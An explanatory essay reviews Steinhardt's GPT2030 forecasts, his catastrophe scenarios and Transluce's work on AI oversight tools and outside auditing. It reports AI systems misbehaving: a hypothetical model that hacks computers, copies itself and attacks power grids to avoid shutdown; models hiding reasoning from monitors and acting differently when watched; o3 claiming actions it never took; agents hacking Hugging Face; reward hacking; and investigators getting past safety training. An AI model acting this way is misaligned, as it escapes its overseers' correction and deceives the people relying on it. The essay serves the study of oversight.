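
Steinhardt thought autonomy would be the main limit on GPT2030's usefulness. In 2023, models could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck. His "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At 5 times human speed, someone would need to check on it every several hours.

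The closest measure today is METR's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then had AI systems attempt them (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

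A 27-hour horizon is longer than three eight-hour working days, but it doesn't show that the forecast has come true, because the two numbers measure different things. The model may spend much less than 27 hours on a task of that length. It also fails half of those tasks, so a manager would want to check its work. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas Steinhardt was asking how long a model could go without steering on real work, where the goal may be vague or change along the way.

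OpenAI's internal figures are closer to Steinhardt's question. According to Udinmwen, its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on the company's own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He extrapolates METR's trend to 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure would be about 12 minutes. But his 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmark scores, and he acknowledges the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible.

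The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

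Extending the trend has still worked fairly well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra used past doubling times to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, although METR had added harder tasks by then. With three years left, models seem likely to handle several days of unsupervised work by 2030, and Steinhardt's guess may well be too low.

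### What the commenters thought was missing

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, praised the post but noticed that it hardly discussed misalignment. Steinhardt had covered misuse, such as cyberattacks and manipulation. Kokotajlo expected GPT2030 to understand its own situation and pursue goals, and he asked why it wouldn't be a powerful adversary of humanity.

He also thought that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, its abilities would arrive before 2030, because a weaker system in 2027 would already speed up research substantially. Steinhardt's trends left out this feedback, for which there is now some evidence. METR examined research at Anthropic in late 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October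 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Finally, Kokotajlo predicted that once a model could reliably work for a day on many kinds of task, it would very quickly learn to work for weeks, months and beyond. Another commenter disagreed, because even human workers check in with their managers every few days. They could work alone for longer, but they'd lose track of what the manager wants. METR's data doesn't settle this, because a model that succeeds half the time isn't working reliably.

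Some readers thought the whole forecast was too high. A researcher who posts as xuan cited experiments in which transformers, the networks behind GPT models, learned shortcuts instead of general algorithms. She didn't believe more data or compute would fix this. Others replied that seven years was long enough to find better designs. The results in mathematics have since counted against her doubts about superhuman ability, though they don't settle whether the models rely on shortcuts.

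On hacking, several commenters argued that defenders would gain more than attackers because they could use the same AI to find and fix flaws first. Others pointed out that this only helps if people install the fixes, and many devices never get updates.

### Drives and misuse

Steinhardt discussed misalignment in *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (October 2023). He defines a drive as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. A chatbot that invents a fact shows unwanted behaviour, but it has an unwanted drive if it then insists on the fact and tries to convince a sceptical user.

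Reward hacking and the emergent deception he had described in February can both produce such drives. In one experiment on reward hacking, a network trained to maximise the speed of traffic on a highway blocked the on-ramps. A drive can also develop from a skill that was useful in training, much as cats evolved to hunt to survive and still kill birds when they are well fed. Steinhardt suggests that something similar happened with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that was instructed to keep its rules private and threatened users who revealed them. This is a guess based on a few conversations. He also cites more systematic tests by Perez and colleagues, though these covered only single answers. Models with at least 10 billion parameters tended to agree with a user's stated views, and larger models did so more.

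Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a strong enough drive could lead a capable system to seek them without limit. Steinhardt expects training to curb most drives, much as drinking ends thirst, because a system that pursued only one thing would score badly on everything else. He sees three ways this could fail. A drive might be so widely useful that training never curbs it, later training on a narrow task might remove the limit, or the drive might appear too rarely in training to be corrected. One such failure would be enough for his argument, but he doesn't estimate how common they would be.

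Misuse makes all of this more likely. Someone who trains a model for cyberattacks rewards aggressive behaviour and probably takes fewer precautions. Steinhardt thought careful developers could probably solve misalignment if they worked hard enough, so he expected some of the largest risks to come from careless or malicious ones.

### Four routes to catastrophe

*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (November 2023) turns these ideas into four stories about GPT2030++, a system with GPT2030's abilities plus human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world. Steinhardt's median date for such a system was 2035. For each story, he gave a 3% to 20% probability that "something like it" is possible. The probability of the catastrophe itself is lower, because a system would also have to attempt it and succeed.

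In the first story, a company trains a model to look up information that helps with its tasks, and the model acquires a drive to gather information. A curious user asks it for everything known about physics and leaves it running in a loop for weeks. Each output becomes part of the text the model works from, so the longer it gathers information, the stronger its tendency to gather more, until this tendency outweighs its safety training. It hacks into other computers and copies itself onto them to work faster. It then predicts that people will shut it down when they find out, so it attacks power grids and communications to stop them.

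One reader questioned the middle of this chain, because continuing a pattern explains why the model would keep looking things up but not why it would adopt a new strategy, breaking into computers. Steinhardt would have to explain that change by the planning ability he assumes GPT2030++ has, so the story depends heavily on that assumption.

Steinhardt did check whether the model could get enough computing power. To do 50 years of thinking in a week, it would need about 2,600 copies running at human speed. He assumes that human speed is 4 tokens a second and that each token takes up to 10¹⁴ operations, so the copies would need up to about 10¹⁸ operations a second. In June he had put human speed at about 8 tokens a second, which would halve the number of copies the same computing power could run. CoreWeave, a cloud company, already had at least 3,500 suitable chips in 2023, and 30% of them would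 have been enough.

Home computers are much less promising. Engineers told Steinhardt that spreading a large model across them would waste about 99.9% of their computing power, which raises the requirement to 10²¹ operations a second. His largest estimate for a network of hacked machines was just under 10²⁰. Such a network might be able to run smaller copies of the model, but he found the data-centre route more plausible.

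The other stories take different routes:

- Companies compete by making their AI systems ever more ruthless in business, and one system secretly builds weapons into household robots that hundreds of millions of people buy.
- A government trains a model to spread through an enemy's computers. Some copies lose the restriction to that target and infect most of the world's devices.
- Terrorists use a stolen biology model to help them develop a virus. The two biologists Steinhardt consulted thought this version was probably infeasible, but that other routes to a virus killing 1% to 10% of people were more plausible.

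He found the business and cyberattack stories most plausible, then the information-gathering one, then the virus. Working through the details of hacking and bioweapons moderately lowered his estimate of catastrophic risk, because both turned out harder than he had expected.

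## The case for using AI to understand AI, and for oversight by outsiders

Some of Steinhardt's catastrophe scenarios begin with a drive in an AI system that its developers failed to notice. He now spends most of his time on tools meant to help developers detect such drives. In a 2026 essay he argues for oversight assistants, which are AI systems trained specifically to find, describe and explain the behaviour of other AI systems.

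Companies oversee AI mostly with human labour. People rate a model's answers during training, and researchers then look for unwanted behaviour, sometimes with a chatbot's help. Steinhardt thinks people can't keep up this way as models improve, because errors get harder to spot. There is also too much to read. A single collection of records from AI agents can contain 400 million tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, his figure for human thinking, one person would need about a year and a half without sleep to read it.

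Ordinary chatbots will become superhuman overseers only once general AI is superhuman, which Steinhardt considers too late. Their abilities are also uneven, so a model may be better at a task than at helping someone check it. He therefore wants oversight to improve faster than general ability.

He thinks this is possible because many oversight tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware could take a huge search, but confirming that the request works is comparatively easy. If a computer can do the checking, developers can use the result as a training reward, as they did to improve models at mathematics and coding. A small group could then build excellent oversight tools without owning a frontier model. Steinhardt supports this with two sets of experiments.

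### Describing neurons

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each token of text. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a Transluce project that included Steinhardt, describes all 458,752 neurons in a small version of Llama, Meta's open model.

An "explainer" model received 10 to 20 of the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly and suggested descriptions of the neuron. A second model, the simulator, received only a description and predicted the neuron's activations on excerpts the explainer hadn't received. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For example, one neuron responded to text in several languages on unrelated subjects. The guess that it tracked technical or official terms scored 0.01, while the guess that it tracked word fragments like "ab" and "stab"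 scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues then trained new explainers on the best descriptions. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The full set of automatic descriptions cost about $21,000, or under 5 cents a neuron. But the simulator had been trained on similar machine-written descriptions, which may have favoured the automatic ones. With a simulator that hadn't been trained on them, the gap was smaller, with 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The explainer also made 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three.

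Steinhardt says that a specialised explainer built on Llama beat GPT-4, and he calls this direct evidence that oversight can advance separately from general ability. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because Choi and colleagues compared their explainer directly with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. GPT-4 is relevant only because an earlier method used it to write explanations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced that method in 2023. Most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, and the average score was 0.151, but they described neurons in a different model, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

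The Llama explainer was also trained on descriptions from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. It then slightly outscored that model, a good result for a small model, but the descriptions that beat the human expert came from GPT-4o-mini. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that open models without specialised training explained a network's features somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. So the specialised training probably matters, but developers may still need a strong model to produce the training data.

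A reader asked whether the explainer might have learned to get high scores without writing accurate descriptions. Steinhardt replied that the score depends on real activations, but conceded that the explainer was probably exploiting the simulator to some extent. When his team checked some descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones seemed better. Even a good description covers only the text that activates a neuron most strongly, and it doesn't explain how the model uses that neuron to reach a decision.

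### Searching for unwanted behaviour

The other line of experiments is on behaviour elicitation, the search for inputs that make a model show a given behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Steinhardt, trained "investigator" models to do the searching.

It's hard to find a prompt that produces a given response, but easy to run a prompt and record what comes back. Li and colleagues therefore ran many prompts through the target model and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. They then rewarded the investigator for prompts that made the desired response more likely. It tended to settle on one strategy, such as asking the target to repeat some text, so in later rounds they penalised strategies it had already found.

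With 25 attempts at each case, the investigator got a small Llama model to support a common misconception in 85% of cases. It also elicited 81% of a set of disturbed behaviours from a psychiatric manual. The first stage of training alone reached 82% and 76%, so the reinforcement learning added only a few points. The same Llama model was both target and judge, which makes the scores less convincing than an independent judge's would be.

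Investigator models with only 1 billion parameters could get past the safety training of a model eight times their size. This supports Steinhardt's claim that an overseer can be smaller than the model it oversees. But prompts developed against the small Llama model worked less than a third of the time on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Rare behaviours are harder to search for because an investigator that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. In 2025 Neil Chowdhury and others at Transluce developed a method that estimates a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows a behaviour, and uses this bound to guide the search. According to *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page from the maths education channel 3Blue1Brown, the investigators found that large open models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

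A year later, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. Some were dangerous and others merely odd, such as replying in Russian to an English question about a lifeboat. How often a pattern appeared ranged from about 1% of responses to nearly all of them.

Checking these results was harder than one would expect from Steinhardt's argument. Checking may be easier than searching, but it still takes skilled human work. An early version of the automatic judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, and search methods often exploit errors like that. People had to review examples over several rounds until the judge's verdicts matched theirs. MATS, the training programme, still lists robust judges for Transluce's tools among the projects Steinhardt offers to supervise.

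### From single tasks to a full assistant

Steinhardt sorts oversight by three questions and three sources of data:

| Question | Model behaviour | Internal activity | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Analyse records of an agent's work | Describe what activates a neuron | Find out what a dataset contains |
| What could have happened? | Search for prompts that elicit a behaviour | Search for inputs that activate a feature | Search for training sets that would cause a behaviour |
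| Why did it happen? | Change parts of a prompt and see what matters | Trace a behaviour to the features behind it | Trace a behaviour to training examples |

Steinhardt expects progress in one cell to help in others. For example, researchers who can describe a model's features can more easily work out which ones caused a behaviour.

Some of the questions are easier to check than others. A prompt that elicits a harmful answer proves that the model can give one, and researchers can test a proposed cause by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Summaries are harder to check because an accurate one can still leave out the most important event. Steinhardt suggests comparing pairs of summaries, since a fuller one would expose the omission, but this only works if one assistant has found what the other missed.

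Predictive Concept Decoders, another Transluce project, attempt to answer the "why" question. They translate a model's internal activity into a short list of concepts and use the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. With more training, their answers became more accurate and the concepts easier to understand. 3Blue1Brown reports that the decoders can reveal things a model hides or fails to mention, such as a secret hint it has received.

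Docent, Transluce's tool for reading agent records, is closest to the full assistant Steinhardt has in mind. A user starts with a vague concern, such as whether an agent is cheating, and Docent finds examples and asks follow-up questions until the concern is precise enough to check. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's other co-founder, also describes this approach in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025).

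In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Using Docent, Transluce found that the new model had run out of time on 49% of tasks, compared with 29% for the older model, so the lower score did not necessarily mean that the new model was less capable. The instructions had never mentioned a time limit.

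Steinhardt would judge such tools by how well people can answer questions about an AI system after using them. This is a good test, because a fluent explanation is useless if people still can't predict what the system will do.

### What an overseer could miss

Some behaviour is hard to check even after someone has found it. One reader of the essay gave the examples of code that cheats well enough to fool experts and a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replied that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that people can check. This is plausible, but he hasn't yet shown it for deception, where each step may look harmless on its own.

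The reader also worried about using overseers in training. If developers penalise a model whenever the overseer finds a problem, the model may learn to hide problems. They could use the overseer only for audits, but then it would do less to improve the model. Steinhardt agreed with most of this and suggested that developers might find better ways to train models by studying how training data shapes behaviour.

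In Steinhardt's 2023 calculation, deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting away with it is high enough. A better overseer lowers that chance, but training against the overseer could raise it again.

Steinhardt hopes that a powerful enough overseer would catch a capable model that set out to deceive it. He adds that overseers can be much smaller than frontier models, so they're less likely to develop strange properties of their own. The reader replied that a model might still learn to fool an overseer that was superhuman at grading. Neither side had much evidence, but early tests suggest that auditing agents need to improve a lot. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers report that their agent found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, or 42% when they combined the findings of many agents.

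Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably reveal whether a very advanced AI is deceptive, though he used to think it could. Researchers' tools miss things, and there is no independent record of what a model is doing to check their findings against. If they find no sign of deception, they can't easily tell whether they have looked at enough of the model. He thinks tests of outward behaviour are unreliable too, so he recommends combining several imperfect methods.

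This is the most serious problem for Steinhardt's argument, because finding a failure is very different from ruling one out. Anyone can check a harmful response once a search has found it. If the search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have been too weak. Oversight assistants could therefore uncover many more failures without giving anyone good reason to call a system safe. Nanda still thinks such work is worth funding, and he publicly encouraged donations to Transluce.

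Recent findings also suggest that relying on what models write is becoming riskier. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

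One reason is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without showing any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Newer models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, and they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its tests don't show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

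The trend may be hard to avoid. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. So tools like Docent, which read an agent's records, will probably miss more. This makes tools that look inside models more valuable, but it doesn't resolve Nanda's doubts about them.

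### Measurement as a route to regulation

Steinhardt also has a political reason for building these tools. In an essay on AI governance, he argues that safety work inside companies does little to change their incentives, and that technical people who move into policy give up their main advantage. He recommends building technology that makes regulation possible by either measuring a problem or making good behaviour cheaper.

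His examples come mostly from climate policy and food safety. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. The EU then required satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. Fuel-economy rules depended on the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance so that regulators can test every car the same way. Cost also matters. Depots offering subsidised pasteurised milk showed that there was a market for it, and commercial investment later made it cheap enough to become standard.

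For AI, he wants public measures of behaviors such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Companies already compete for places on chatbot leaderboards, so they might also compete to look honest. Standard tests would also make laws easier to enforce, since developers now largely decide how to measure their own systems. He cites METR's time horizons as a useful measure, but METR often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations, and tools that reduce this work could make careful testing routine.

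The analogy works best as an argument for making tests standard and cheaper. A regulator can't compare two companies that test different things, and few companies will pay for months of expert work unless they have to. The analogy works less well for what the tests measure, because people disagree about what counts as deception or excessive flattery, while methane is easy to define. Steinhardt acknowledges that AI has no measure as obvious as carbon dioxide.

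Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models may do something similar without anyone programming them to. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Standardising tests makes them easier to enforce, but may also help models detect them.

Measurement is rarely enough by itself. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, yet global emissions kept rising for decades. Steinhardt's examples are all successes, so they show that measurement can help regulation but not how often it does. He thinks voters and politicians already want to regulate AI and mostly lack the tools. If he's wrong, better measurements will help much less.

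### Who should do the overseeing

Steinhardt wants outsiders to do much of this work because AI companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products. Specialised assistants would help, since universities, governments and non-profits could use them without a frontier lab's budget. Transluce, for example, tested OpenAI's o3 before release and found that it persistently claimed to have taken actions it hadn't.

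A larger project shows what outsiders can do and how much they depend on companies. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users in a mental health crisis. Newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulated users more realistic by supplying anonymised patterns from real chats, which Transluce couldn't have got without their cooperation.

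Companies can also limit what outsiders examine. In August 2026, METR published an independent investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest.

Steinhardt hopes technology can make companies less reluctant to give auditors access to their models. With a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, auditors could test a model without being able to copy it. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, tried this with Google in 2026. AVERI's test questions and the weights of a small Gemini model went into the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI could read the answers.

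The trial worked, but AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code and still had to trust Google's own services to verify the enclave. Nobody published the model's score. The computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which better hardware won't reduce much.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader outside oversight. Miles Brundage heads AVERI, and one of his 47 co-authors, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance. Like Steinhardt, Brundage and his co-authors are concerned about conflicts of interest and interested in confidential access. But they want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. An assistant that reads transcripts and neurons can't do all of that, so auditors would also interview staff and read governance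 records.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet, and they recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

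Illinois has since made some outside auditing compulsory through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, developers of frontier AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits every year and publish summaries. The law gives companies a reason to pay for oversight, which Steinhardt's tools alone wouldn't do. But a compliance audit can be much narrower than what Brundage and colleagues propose, and Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such laws contain little detail on how to give auditors access securely.

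AVERI takes no money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. To pay for audits, Brundage has suggested a shared industry fund, or a rule that lets companies pay for an auditor but not choose one.

Transluce also has a financial interest here, because it earns revenue from the oversight tools it builds. In a fundraising appeal for $11 million, it put earned revenue at about 20% of its funding and said it hoped to grow this into a sustainable business. It is also a contractor for the EU's AI Office. More than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models Transluce also evaluates. If those companies become important customers, Transluce will have a conflict of interest of its own. Donations reduce the risk of bias, as does publishing its tools, which lets other researchers check its results.
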